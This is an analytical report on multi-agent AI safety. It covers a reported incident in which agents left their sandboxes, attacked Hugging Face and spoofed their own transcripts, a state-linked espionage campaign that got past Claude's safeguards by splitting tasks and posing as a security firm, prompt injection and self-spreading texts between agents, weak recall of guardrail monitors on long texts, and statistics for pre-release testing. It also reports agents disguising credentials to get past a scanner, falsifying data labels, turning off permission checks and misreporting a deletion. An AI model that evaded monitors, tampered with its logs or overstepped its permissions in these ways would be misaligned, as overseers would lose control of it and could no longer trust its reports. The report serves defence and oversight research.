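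The Cooperative AI Foundation, which published Anderson's analysis, sees the incident as a sign of correlated misalignment arising within a context. In correlated misalignment, many agents misbehave together, so their failures are not independent. It arises within a context when something the agents read during a run triggers it. If each of the 533 agents had independently had a 2 per cent chance of joining the attack, about 11 would have joined. A developer who had measured that rate in separate runs would have had no reason to expect almost 500 to join.

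The rapid rise in participation supports this reading, as does the agent that changed its mind when it read "GO". But besides the context, the agents shared a model that had learned to probe its surroundings, and most had a task they could not complete. The evidence fits the explanation that training produced the tendency and the message board brought it out in hundreds of agents at once. It does not show how strongly a different model would have reacted to the same messages.

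Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, goes further in her own name and calls the incident a large step towards loss of control. The agents left their sandboxes, worked for days against the wishes of the company that ran them, and told no human. On 19 July, after the first agents had been stopped, agents running on a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left in the store and used them to regain administrator access.

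The agents' aims are evidence against the most alarming version of this view. They were trying to pass a test, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs that they tried to hide from people. Many volunteered for experiments that could end their own runs, which does not suggest a drive to survive. But people can lose control even of agents with modest aims. OpenAI itself calls the incident a "warning shot" and says that models now have abilities that could lead to a real loss of control.

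## Misuse of long contexts and agent teams by people

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to, but people can also use agents to cause harm on purpose. They can run their own agents to commit a crime, or trick agents that work for someone else. A malicious operator benefits when an agent reliably follows its operator's orders, while an outsider has to get the agent to follow orders from someone other than its operator.

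### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude Code to break into other organisations' systems. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025. It calls the group GTG-1002 and says that the Chinese state sponsors it. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

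People chose the targets. The group's software then used Claude to divide each attack into technical tasks for subagents. The subagents mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses, tested stolen login details and sorted stolen data by intelligence value. They worked on several targets at once and kept notes in files, so a campaign could resume days later. Most of the hacking tools were standard open-source programs.

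Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, authorised the use of stolen credentials and decided which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data. It claimed to have credentials that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. That obstacle is probably smaller now, given that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face with nobody checking their results.

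Anthropic's account warrants some caution. It does not name the victims or present the evidence that China was responsible. It also leaves out technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that other companies could look for in their records. The 80 to 90 per cent figure is hard to interpret. Anthropic inferred it from the pace and volume of requests, and puts the human share at 10 to 20 per cent of the effort. But measured by time, people did only about 3 to 4 per cent of the work in the example above, whether we compare the two shortest durations or the two longest. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it uses the report to urge security teams to adopt AI for defence. But it also admits that attackers got past its safeguards, which a company would have little reason to invent.

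Anthropic eventually detected the sustained activity. Over the next ten days, it banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It then improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. The report does not say how well either works. Anthropic published another report, *Countering misuse of AI*, in September 2026. The malware catalogue Malpedia tags it with more than 30 labels like GTG-1002, but these alone do not show how many cases involved teams of agents.

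### Why harmless-looking parts pass

The attackers got past Claude's training by claiming to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences, and by giving each subagent a task that looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic calls the false identity the key to starting the attack, but does not measure how much each trick contributed.

Splitting a harmful project into separate requests makes the attacker harder to detect. Suppose one in 10,000 people who ask for help with security work is an attacker, and an attacker is twice as likely as an honest user to make any given request. One such request raises the chance that its sender is an attacker to only 0.02 per cent, far too low to justify blocking it. Fifteen requests from the same person would raise it to 77 per cent, if each counted as independent evidence. A check that looks at each request separately can't combine that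 evidence. Neither can a subagent, because its brief covers only its own task.

Even a provider that sees all the requests may not be able to tell an attack from an authorised security test, because the two involve many of the same steps. The difference is whether the system's owner agreed to the test, and the provider would have to verify that separately.

Anderson cites work by Makins and colleagues showing that monitoring each agent's transcript separately fails when someone splits a harmful task among agents. Claude Fable has stricter classifiers that try to block every request in the highest-risk fields, whatever its apparent purpose. Anderson warns that attackers may still be able to exploit the model in other fields. Open-weight models are even more exposed because their safety depends on refusals.

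### More reading, longer memory and trusted messages

Outsiders can manipulate an agent through prompt injection, which means planting text in material the agent reads so that it treats the text as an instruction. This is possible because the user's instructions, web pages and messages from other agents all enter the context window as tokens, and the model has to infer which to follow.

When an agent reads more text, more people have a chance to influence it. The agent in the payment job reads three million tokens of code, and if that code includes open-source packages, strangers wrote part of it. The agent may also read web documentation and error messages from outside services. Its user is unlikely to read all of this and may not notice a planted instruction until the agent has acted on it.

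Planted text can keep affecting an agent in later sessions if the agent copies it into notes that those sessions load. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of research on agent security, reports that attacks persist for a long time once they reach an agent's memory. Compaction can make this worse if a summary keeps an instruction but omits that it came from a web page.

In a team, one agent can read the planted text and another can do the damage. Suppose one subagent in the payment job reads outside documentation but has no permission to change anything. If its report includes a planted instruction, an orchestrator with more access may carry it out. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) points out that agents usually trust one another's messages and that no filter checks them, so planted text can bypass the checks on outside material.

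*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 such routes on a six-agent system designed to resemble those in commercial use. Without the paper's proposed defences, 31.2 per cent of injections succeeded.

### Agents that obeyed strangers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues describe two weeks in February 2026 during which 20 AI researchers interacted with six agents and tried to make them fail. The agents ran on OpenClaw, the assistant software that Summer Yue had connected to her inbox. Four used the open model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, its own virtual machine, an email account and files that served as long-term memory. It could run any command on its machine and change its own instructions. Owners, agents and other people talked in shared chat channels.

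The agents carried out most requests from people who were not their owners. One researcher complained to an agent called Ash about a lost email, accused it of breaching his privacy and said time was running out. Ash gave him a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and later the full text of nine. Another agent refused to reveal a social security number in an email. When the researcher asked for the whole email instead, the agent forwarded it with the number, bank details and medical information still in it.

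The second case resembles the splitting of harmful tasks, because the request looked harmless but granting it caused the same harm. The agents refused some requests that looked suspicious, such as requests for their configuration files. One also refused to arrange a meeting with its owner, but gave away his private email address in the process.

Some of the damage directly affected the agents' owners. The agent Ash wiped its own email set-up to protect a stranger's secret, with the stranger's approval but not its owner's. It then reported that it had deleted the secret, although the email was still in the online mailbox. In another test, a researcher got two agents to keep replying to each other for about an hour, using their owner's computing resources. A simple request to monitor a file left two programs running with no condition for stopping.

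The study shows that these failures can happen, but not how often, because the researchers were looking for weaknesses and needed only one example of each. They also gave strangers direct access to the agents' chat channels, against OpenClaw's security advice. A careful owner could have prevented some of the failures by restricting who could write to the agents and which commands the agents could run.

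### Text that spreads from agent to agent

A single planted text can reach many more agents if it includes an instruction for each one to pass it on. An honest mistake can also spread through a team, but it contains no such instruction. Researchers have studied deliberate spread since at least 2024, when Lee and Tiwari showed in *Prompt Infection* that a compromised agent can copy a malicious prompt to the agents connected to it. According to *Prompt Injection 2.0*, the spread followed the patterns of an epidemic.

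In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied texts that spread by persuading agents to pass them on, without software that copies them automatically. Claude models refused to write such texts, so the researchers used Kimi K2.5. Refusals by one developer's models therefore offer limited protection when a capable open model will write the texts.

In the first experiment, six agents shared a coding project. One of them carried the planted idea and could only send messages to the others. The researchers counted another agent as infected if its final notes clearly promoted the idea. Harmless ideas, such as a love of whales, spread among agents running nearly every model tested. The idea that AI should dominate people spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. Even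 with Gemini, seriously harmful actions were rare. In one of 20 trials, the agents sent commands to the cloud service that hosted them.

Far fewer agents adopted an idea, whether harmful or harmless, when the carrier could reach only one agent, which then had to pass it on to the rest.

The second experiment simulated a large, loose network. Agents met in pairs and lost their context after each session, so a planted text could persist only in files. The texts contained instructions ranging from saving an advertisement to deleting a user's files. The results depended heavily on where an agent stored the text.

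| Where the agent stored the text | Next agent infected | Agent did not pass it on | Next agent did not take it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| File loaded into its standing instructions | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Another file | 17% | 68% | 14% |

If an agent infects each new agent it meets with probability *p*, it must meet more than 1/*p* new agents for the infection to grow. This threshold is about 1.8 agents for the first row and 5.9 for the second. Preventing agents from rewriting their own standing instructions would therefore make it much harder, though not impossible, for such texts to spread.

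More capable models were not always safer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to the planted text and warned the other agent even when the text was in its own instructions. GPT-5.4 had resisted the idea of AI dominance in the coding project, but was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 to texts that asked for an action. A model that refuses an extreme opinion may still carry out a harmful task presented as useful.

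The most effective defence was adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's standing instructions. Warned agents were almost completely immune, even when the researchers tried to develop texts that would overcome the warning. Some persuaded infected agents to remove the text. Texts also spread much less when the agents believed they were talking on a social network, apparently because this made them more suspicious.

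The researchers also built a local copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but could not produce a text that spread through posts alone. Records from the real Moltbook contained several attempts but no evidence of a very successful one. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited.

They developed the texts mainly against two models and did not study long contexts. A warning that works in a nearly empty window might lose influence after hundreds of thousands of tokens, as other instructions sometimes do. Anderson adds that these texts may have been easy to stop partly because it is hard to simulate ideas that would spread in real groups of agents. The messages that OpenAI's agents shared during the July attack, for example, came from the agents themselves, not from an outsider.

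### Influence that is harder to filter

A message can influence an agent even if a filter would not flag it. In subliminal prompting, text that seems unrelated to a subject makes a model more likely to favour that subject. For example, a certain number may make one model more likely to name lions as its favourite animal.

In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) tested whether this influence can pass through a chain of six agents, all running the same small open model. They told the first agent to love a particular number and had each agent talk to the next. They then asked every agent for its favourite animal and discarded the few conversations that had mentioned the target animal.

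With Qwen2.5-7B, the first agent on average named lions about 20 times as often after a number linked to lions as after a random number. For the last agent, the ratio was about two. Across ten animals, the influence was clear for most at the first three agents, but for only three at the last. The comparison with random numbers matters because talking about any number could greatly change which animals the agents named.

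The effect on truthfulness was much smaller. The researchers tested a three-agent chain on 684 questions about common misconceptions. The last agent answered 73.8 per cent correctly after numbers that encouraged false answers and 74.2 per cent after numbers that encouraged true ones. With neutral instructions and no such conversation, the model answered 78.7 per cent correctly. Most of the loss therefore came from the conversation itself, not the hidden influence. The subtitle of *Thought Virus* in the listing by the machine-learning conference ICML, "Spreading Subliminal Biases in Multi-Agent Systems", describes the evidence better than the earlier "Viral Misalignment".

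Filters for harmful content would find little in these messages. Rewording the messages may not help either, since the influence persisted when agents passed on the number in their own words. But the experiments measured how the influence spread and did not test filters against it. The link between a number and an animal also differs between models, so a team that mixes models should be harder to influence in this way. The results show that someone who reads every message may still miss an influence, but they don't show that an attacker could secretly take control of a large modern model.

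### Defences and their measured effects

Developers of coding tools use refusals, classifiers and account bans against malicious operators. Their measures against outsiders include Claude Code's labels on messages between agents and OpenAI's advice to audit project files. The clearest measurements for groups of agents come from researchers' test systems.

| Measure | Threat | Reported result | Source |
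|---|---|---|---|
| Account bans and improved cyber classifiers | Malicious operator | Accounts banned, but no detection rate given | Anthropic |
| Four changes to the design of a six-agent system | Prompt injection | Success rate fell from 31.2% to 4.2% | *Beyond Single-Model Injection* |
| Warning in standing instructions | Self-spreading text | Almost complete immunity | Papadopoulos and colleagues |

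An attack success rate of 4.2 per cent is much lower than 31.2 per cent, but it is still high for an agent with access to valuable systems. At that rate, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have a 58 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The warning is easy to add and worked very well in the tests, but it targets text designed to spread, so it might not stop an instruction meant for a single agent.

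Permissions can limit the damage when these measures fail. In the payment job, the subagent that reads outside documentation could run on its own machine without passwords, and changes to the live system could still require the user's approval. Separate machines matter because taking over one agent in today's teams often gives an attacker access to the machine they all share, as Papadopoulos and colleagues note. Permissions cannot stop a malicious operator, however, because the operator sets them. Anthropic could ban the accounts behind GTG-1002 because the group was using its service, but no provider could have done this if the group had run an open model on its own computers.

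## Monitoring long transcripts and many agents

A company can stop a harmful agent or ban its operator only once it notices what is happening. To do this, companies use monitors, which are models or programs that read an agent's actions and flag or stop harmful ones. Some monitors read a single command just before it runs, while others read a whole transcript, including the agent's reasoning if the developer logs it. The monitor produces a verdict or a score. If the score passes a threshold, the software blocks the action, pauses the run or alerts a person.

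Recall is the share of harmful cases that a monitor catches, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging a case raises both.

In the payment job, a monitor should raise the alarm if the agent connects to the live customer database. In a long run, the monitor may miss that one command in a transcript of perhaps a million tokens. With a large team of agents, there may be so many false alerts that whoever reviews them misses the real one. An agent that tampers with its own records may also hide the command that really ran.

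### Recall in long texts

Guardrail models, among the simplest monitors, are classifiers that label a text as safe or unsafe. Companies use them to check what users send to a chatbot and what it answers. Developers train and test them almost entirely on short texts. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) measured how these models perform as texts get longer. They took passages labelled safe or unsafe from 17 benchmarks and added harmless Wikipedia text around them to make texts of 256 to 32,768 words. They tested 13 open models, two of them in both a strict and a loose setting, which gave 15 sets of results.

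Recall on unsafe passages fell by an average of 50 percentage points from the shortest texts to the longest. The share of safe texts that the models labelled correctly changed by an average of 1.3 points. The table shows six of the models.

| Guardrail model | Unsafe texts caught, 256 words | Unsafe texts caught, 32,768 words | Safe texts passed, 256 words | Safe texts passed, 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
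| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7% | 68.9% | 81.1% | 79.9% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9% | 50.3% | 67.2% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 87.9% | 33.5% | 84.8% | 95.3% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66.1% | 14.5% | 92.1% | 98.3% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4% | 0.1% | 83.8% | 56.9% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 41.5% | 0.0% | 95.8% | 100.0% |

ShieldGemma-9B labelled all of the longest texts as safe, so a company that tested only for false alarms would have given it a perfect score. WildGuard-7B's collapse was partly due to a different problem. At the longest length, it gave no readable verdict in about 40 per cent of cases, and the researchers counted these as mistakes.

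Detection could weaken in a long text because the unsafe passage makes up a smaller share of it (dilution), or because the model handles any long input badly. To separate the two effects, Chen and colleagues filled whole texts with copies of the unsafe passage, which removed dilution. Recall still fell from 85.4 to 67.5 per cent as the texts got longer. With a single copy surrounded by Wikipedia text, it fell from 76.0 to 25.1 per cent. If the two effects simply add up, length alone explains about a third of the loss in the second test and dilution explains the rest.

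Measurements inside six of the models support this. As the texts grew, each model's attention to the unsafe passage when reaching its verdict fell to between a third and a fifth of its earlier level. Recall rose from 48 to 70 per cent when the researchers hid everything except the unsafe passage, but fell to 24 per cent when they kept an equal amount of random filler instead. Shortening the text therefore helps only if the unsafe part stays in, and nobody knows in advance where that part is.

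These small models look for harmful content rather than harmful actions, and the longest texts were only about 44,000 tokens. But the drop also appeared with other kinds of filler, including code, which a coding agent's monitor would have to read. With code, the average recall of six models fell from 84 to 49 per cent. Frontier models used as monitors also miss more harmful actions in very long transcripts, and reminders and more frequent checks only partly solve the problem.

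### Checking a text in pieces

If dilution is the main problem, the obvious fix is to split the text up. Chen and colleagues divided each text into pieces of 64 to 512 words, depending on its length, and had the guardrail model check each piece separately. They treated the whole text as unsafe if the model flagged any piece, or if it had already flagged the text when reading it whole.

They scored the result with F1, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct. On the main test, the average for six models rose from 65 to 82. For the longest texts, the average was 79 with the repair and 40 without it. Across five sets of tests, scores rose by an average of 22 points. PolyGuard-7B and Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, the two of the six that had performed best on long texts, gained almost nothing.

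The researchers also tried sharpening the attention of the few heads that respond most strongly to unsafe text. This raised the scores by 13 points with little overhead, but it requires access to the model's internals, which customers of closed models don't have.

Checking a text in pieces gives the monitor more chances to be wrong. A text of 32,768 words contains 128 pieces of 256 words. If the monitor wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless pieces, and these mistakes are independent, a harmless text of this length has a 72 per cent chance of triggering at least one false alarm. The F1 scores rose despite this, but 58 per cent of the texts in the main test were unsafe. In ordinary use hardly any would be, so false alarms would matter much more.

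Checking an agent often also raises the cost. Suppose an agent works for 200 rounds and adds 5,000 tokens in each. A monitor that reads the transcript once, at the end, reads a million tokens. If it rereads the whole transcript after every tenth round, it reads 10.5 million, and if it does so after every round, about 100 million. Discounts for repeated text would reduce the bill. The monitor could also read only the newest rounds, but it might miss an earlier instruction that forbids a command.

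### Ten harmful actions in a million

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a month, of which ten are harmful. A monitor with 80 per cent recall and a false alarm rate of 1 per cent flags eight of the ten, along with about 10,000 harmless actions, so only about one alert in 1,250 is real. If a reviewer needs three minutes for each alert, finding the eight harmful actions takes about 500 hours.

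In general, if a share *h* of actions is harmful, and the monitor has recall *r* and false alarm rate *f*, the share of alerts that are real is

*hr* / (*hr* + (1 − *h*)*f*).

When harmful actions are this rare, reducing false alarms helps reviewers far more than raising recall. Perfect recall would add only two real alerts and leave all 10,000 false ones. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01 per cent would leave only 100 false alerts beside the eight real ones. A second monitor that checks the alerts could reduce false alerts by a similar amount, but only if it makes different mistakes from the first.

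Counting alerts by run can also help. Suppose the million actions come from 5,000 runs of 200 actions each. An ordinary run would produce about two false alarms, while a run containing all ten harmful actions would produce about ten alerts. If false alarms were independent, fewer than one in 20,000 ordinary runs would produce ten. In practice, false alarms cluster, for example in a run that legitimately tests a company's defences. A high count is therefore a good reason to read a run first, but it doesn't prove that the run is harmful.

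The people who read the alerts can also miss harmful actions. Reid and colleagues warn that reviewers facing a stream of requests come to trust the automated output and approve by reflex. They suggest setting a maximum load for each reviewer and, when the queue exceeds it, slowing the system down, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers. They also suggest adding known bad actions to the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers recognised only half of the eight real alerts, the monitor and reviewers together would catch four of the ten harmful actions.

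### Harm that no single transcript shows

In the payment job, one agent might copy customer records into a test folder to check the refunds. Another might then give an outside contractor access to the folder to review the tests. Each agent has followed a reasonable instruction, but together they have leaked customer data. A monitor that reads their transcripts separately finds two ordinary actions. Splitting a harmful task works for attackers for the same reason. Checking a text in pieces has the same weakness, because every piece can look harmless.

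Reading everything together is difficult too. Five agents that each work 200 rounds at 5,000 tokens a round produce five million tokens, several times the largest commercially available context windows. The monitor's developer has to select from the transcripts or summarise them, and may leave out the line about the contractor. Even if all the text fitted, the two relevant commands would be a tiny share of it.

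A program can do part of this work without reading the full text. Reid and colleagues recommend that agents hand over work in messages with fixed fields, such as the sender, the recipient and the delegated task, and that developers map how information moves through the team. They also propose tagging each piece of data with its origin and keeping the tag attached at every handoff, mainly to trace malicious instructions. In the payment job, a program could use a tag on the customer records to detect when the contractor gets access to the folder, even though no single agent did anything unusual.

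Sometimes the records are complete but contain no decisive step, because the harm came from many individually reasonable actions. Reid and colleagues conclude that in such cases the whole set of agents is responsible for the outcome. A monitor required to name one guilty agent would then have no correct answer.

### OpenAI's monitor of whole runs

OpenAI ran into the limits of checking single actions with the long-running internal model that left its sandbox to post benchmark results. On another task, the model found that other systems had submitted successful solutions privately, and it tried to recover them from the server that ran the evaluation. In the process, it disguised a login credential to get past a scanner. It wrote, both in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, that it was trying to get around the scanner. Anyone reading the whole transcript could have seen this, but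 the scanner was checking individual commands for credentials.

OpenAI found that its existing tests had missed such failures. It paused access to the model and built new tests from the incidents. It also added a monitor that checks each run as it happens for signs that the agent is bypassing a user's restriction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and can let the agent continue if the alarm was false.

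A false alarm therefore delays the job without ending it. But the person who decides whether to continue also wants the job finished. On a run that lasts for days, that person may be asleep when the alert arrives, though the agent stays paused in the meantime.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by putting the model back in a small set of situations where it had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. In one, the agent started a second coding session with the usual permission checks turned off, though it didn't need to turn them off. In another, it explored other machines that belonged to its user, then tried and failed to log in to other employees' machines. In a third, it issued a command to end every process it had permission to end on one machine, and the command did no damage only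 because it timed out.

OpenAI does not report how many cases it replayed, what share the monitor caught or how often it raised false alarms. OpenAI deliberately made the first version of the monitor cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less. The model behaves somewhat randomly, so it may not have attempted the same misconduct in every replay. OpenAI had also rebuilt the safeguards in response to incidents like these, so the test is weak evidence of how well they catch new kinds of misbehaviour.

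OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored limited access. That is encouraging, but the monitor and the staff may have missed some cases. A monitor also protects only the runs it covers, and OpenAI's reasoning monitors did not cover the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

### Reading 1,300 transcripts with AI

The researchers from METR and Redwood who investigated that attack afterwards had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises, but a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 250 hours to read a single transcript of five million tokens.

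Wijk and colleagues therefore had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. These agents often managed several layers of subagents. The analysis used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, roughly $300 per transcript. OpenAI raised the team's usage limit to 400 million tokens a minute. It also had to switch off its cyber classifiers for the team because the classifiers had interfered with the analysis.

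The AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and did not always highlight the most important findings. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The researchers took a while to notice some of the errors, and they expect others remain.

Bias may be harder to catch than missing data. Wijk and colleagues found that the model often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. For example, an agent in the attack used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The analyst that reported this did not make clear that it was malicious and deceptive. When the researchers asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated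 the concern, since other agents on the message board had approved the change.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, so the researchers could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. They saw no case of lying but were not confident they would have recognised one. They could have reduced this risk by repeating part of the analysis with another developer's model, although that model might also take the agents' side.

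Some findings are more reliable because the researchers could check them another way. They drew 100 random messages from the board, looked for the action that wrote each one, and concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. Findings that depend on a model's judgement are less stable. By a strict definition, at least 20 per cent of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts, while looser definitions gave about 50 per cent.

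### Transcripts that agents had altered

The agents tried to change their transcripts because they expected a scorer to read them. They eventually found a way to make a transcript show one command while the machine ran another. In one trial, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of such false entries in 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent.

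The investigators found only small, obvious trials. The true share is probably somewhat higher, since the search missed several cases, including one by the agent that had founded the message board. A reader could see an agent prepare for the trick in its transcript, but could not trust the record of what the agent ran after that. More skilful tampering might leave nothing to find. The investigators think it unlikely that this happened, because they would then expect to have seen some attempts of intermediate skill.

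Most of the transcripts also lacked a small part of the agents' activity, partly because resets of their machines had erased it. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, the day after agents gained administrator access to the computers that ran it. The agents could have edited old messages by then, although the investigators saw no sign that they had.

Some agents tried to delete the logs on their own machines, but OpenAI kept the real transcripts elsewhere. The agents also made little effort to falsify their written reasoning, so investigators could compare it with the recorded commands. After the trial with the false word, for example, the agent noted with excitement that the output was not the real one.

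Future agents may not be this easy to check. Reid and colleagues point out that a model's written reasoning does not always match the strategy it acts on. They also warn that monitoring can push agents to communicate in ways the monitor cannot read, and recommend keeping the monitor's scores out of training rewards.

### Controls around the monitor

When a monitor misses one harmful action in five, the misses are less dangerous if the agent cannot do much damage. Isolation limits what an agent can reach, but it has to cover every system that several agents can write to, such as OpenAI's package store in July.

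Narrow permissions limit what an agent can do with the systems it reaches. Reid and colleagues recommend that an agent pass on only the permissions a subtask needs, and that the software check them again at every sensitive action. If the user in the payment job withdraws access to the accounts halfway through, the agent's next attempt to change them should fail, even if it had permission when it started.

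Software outside the agent's machine should write the logs, and the agent should not be able to change them. Records from other systems provide a useful second source. For example, if a transcript shows a harmless command but the live database logged a connection at the same moment, the mismatch exposes the false entry.

Logs help only if they show which agent took each action. If ten subagents share one account, the log records all their actions under one name. Reid and colleagues therefore want every running instance to have its own identity, linked to a named person who is accountable for it. Separate credentials also let the company cut off one agent without stopping the others.

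Finally, someone needs the authority and the means to stop agents. Reid and colleagues recommend that shutting down an orchestrator also shut down its subagents, that agents have a time limit in case this fails, and that the platform cap how many can run at once. This works when the agents form a tree. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had started separately and found one another later, so stopping any one of them would have left the rest running. For such a group, the operator needs a way to stop everything that uses the same run, store or credential, and to cancel shared credentials. The person on duty should be able to do this before anyone has worked out exactly what the agents are doing.

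### Agents with different owners

These controls assume that one organisation runs all the agents. When agents belong to different owners, nobody can see or stop the whole group. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations by how much authority the agents' owners share. They wrote their study for the Australian government, but it does not commit the government to any policy.

| Situation | Who can act | What monitoring can rely on |
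|---|---|---|
| One organisation runs every agent | That organisation, across the whole system | Its own logs, identities and power to stop any agent |
| Several organisations work under agreed rules | Each organisation for its own agents, and the shared body or platform for what passes between them | Shared identities and a common log that reveals tampering |
| Agents meet on the open internet with no common authority | Each organisation for its own agents, with wider measures left to voluntary cooperation | Verification of each interaction, with no trust by default |

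Suppose a shop's buying agent and a supplier's selling agent agree on a disastrous order. Each company has a log of its own agent, but neither can reconstruct the whole exchange or cancel the deal alone. The companies could agree on rules for adding signed records of their agents' actions to a common log. Neither company could later replace its signed records with different versions, though a signature would not prove that the recorded action happened. The rules would also need to set out how to settle disputes and how long either side has to cancel an order.

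Sometimes an owner has little reason to look for a problem, for example when its pricing agent colludes with others in an online marketplace. Reid and colleagues would therefore have the marketplace compare price movements across sellers. The rules would require sellers to monitor their own agents and share the results, and the marketplace could suspend agents whose prices rose together.

An organisation can also move into a less controlled situation without noticing. A company may build a customer service agent to talk to people and monitor it as part of a system the company owns entirely. Once a customer sends an agent instead, part of that system belongs to someone else. The company can still check what its own agent reveals or promises, but it has no right to read the other agent's transcript and may not know who owns that agent.

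Hugging Face was in a similar position in July. It could lock the agents out of its servers, but it could not read their transcripts, and only OpenAI could shut them down.

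## Testing long runs and groups of agents before release

Monitors only work once an agent is running, so developers also test models before release. A typical safety test gives one instance a short prompt and scores the answer. In the payment job, such a test might show that the agent agrees to leave the live customer database alone. But the agent might lose that rule after two summaries, or an agent that joins later might never receive it. Similarly, Anthropic argued in a paper of 13 November 2026 that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real use, according to Kumari in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

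### What a clean result rules out

If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking a rule in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one violation in *n* runs is 1 − 0.999*ⁿ*. A developer who tests the agent in 10 runs therefore has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing a violation, but the chance that at least one occurs when customers start 10,000 runs is more than 99.99 per cent.

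If the true rate is *p*, the probability that all *n* runs are clean is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. This falls below 5 per cent once *p* is above roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. At 95 per cent confidence, 300 clean runs rule out only rates above about 1 per cent, and it takes 30,000 clean runs to rule out a rate of one in 10,000.

Small tests can easily miss rare misbehaviour. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task, and the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). With 100 runs, Apollo would have had an 84 per cent chance of seeing no falsification. A test of that size was enough to detect the behaviour in the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs.

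The strength of a test result also depends on what counts as one trial. In September 2026 OpenAI launched "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. OpenAI tested them in 100 runs, each with 500 simulated emails, of which 166 were attacks. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. If each attack email were an independent trial, this would rule out success rates above about 0.02 per cent. But all the emails in a run reach the same agent in the same context, so it is safer to count each run as one trial. With 100 trials, the result rules out only the possibility that attacks succeed in more than about 3 per cent of runs.

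Many short tests cannot always replace a long one. If an agent has a constant one in 10,000 chance of breaking a rule in each round, 50 tests of 20 rounds are as likely to reveal it as one run of 1,000 rounds. But if the agent breaks the rule only after its context has been summarized twice, 20-round tests that end before then will never reveal it. Similarly, testing agents one at a time cannot show how many would follow another agent's lead.

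### The shortage and cost of long tests

Long test tasks are scarce. Of the 228 tasks that METR uses to measure how long a job models can handle, only five would take a skilled person 16 hours or more. Solving one more of those five raises a model's score on them by 20 percentage points, so that score is weak evidence of how well the model handles such long jobs in general.

Long runs are also expensive. An agent that works for 200 rounds and adds 5,000 tokens in each sends about 100 million tokens, because every round resends the earlier text. At GPT-6 Astra's discounted price for repeated text, that costs about $100, before the price of new text and the surcharge on long requests. Three hundred such runs would cost at least $30,000, and 300 runs with teams of five would cost at least $150,000. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 for a single agent would cost at least $3 million. A developer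 pays less to run its own model, but it still needs the computing time.

### What developers test now

OpenAI has tried to imitate long runs by giving Astra a deadline, from four minutes to a year, and a simulated clock that the model can check or use to wait. In one test, the model met a warning it should have respected, and looked for a way round it in 17.2 per cent of runs with the shortest deadline and 15.0 per cent with the longest. Having more time seems to make little difference. However, a simulated year of waiting does not fill the context window with a year's work, so the test provides little evidence about the effects of faded instructions or repeated summaries.

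Another of OpenAI's tests is closer to real long work. A dot completes a first task, five or ten related tasks and a final task, all in the same environment. The dot's permissions often change from task to task without the user saying so. OpenAI saw no severe breaches, but milder ones, such as carrying information between unrelated tasks, occurred in 8.6 per cent of samples with five tasks in between and 19.7 per cent with ten. If the risk per task were constant, the second figure would be only about 14 per cent, so the risk may grow as tasks accumulate. Chance could also explain the difference if there were few samples.

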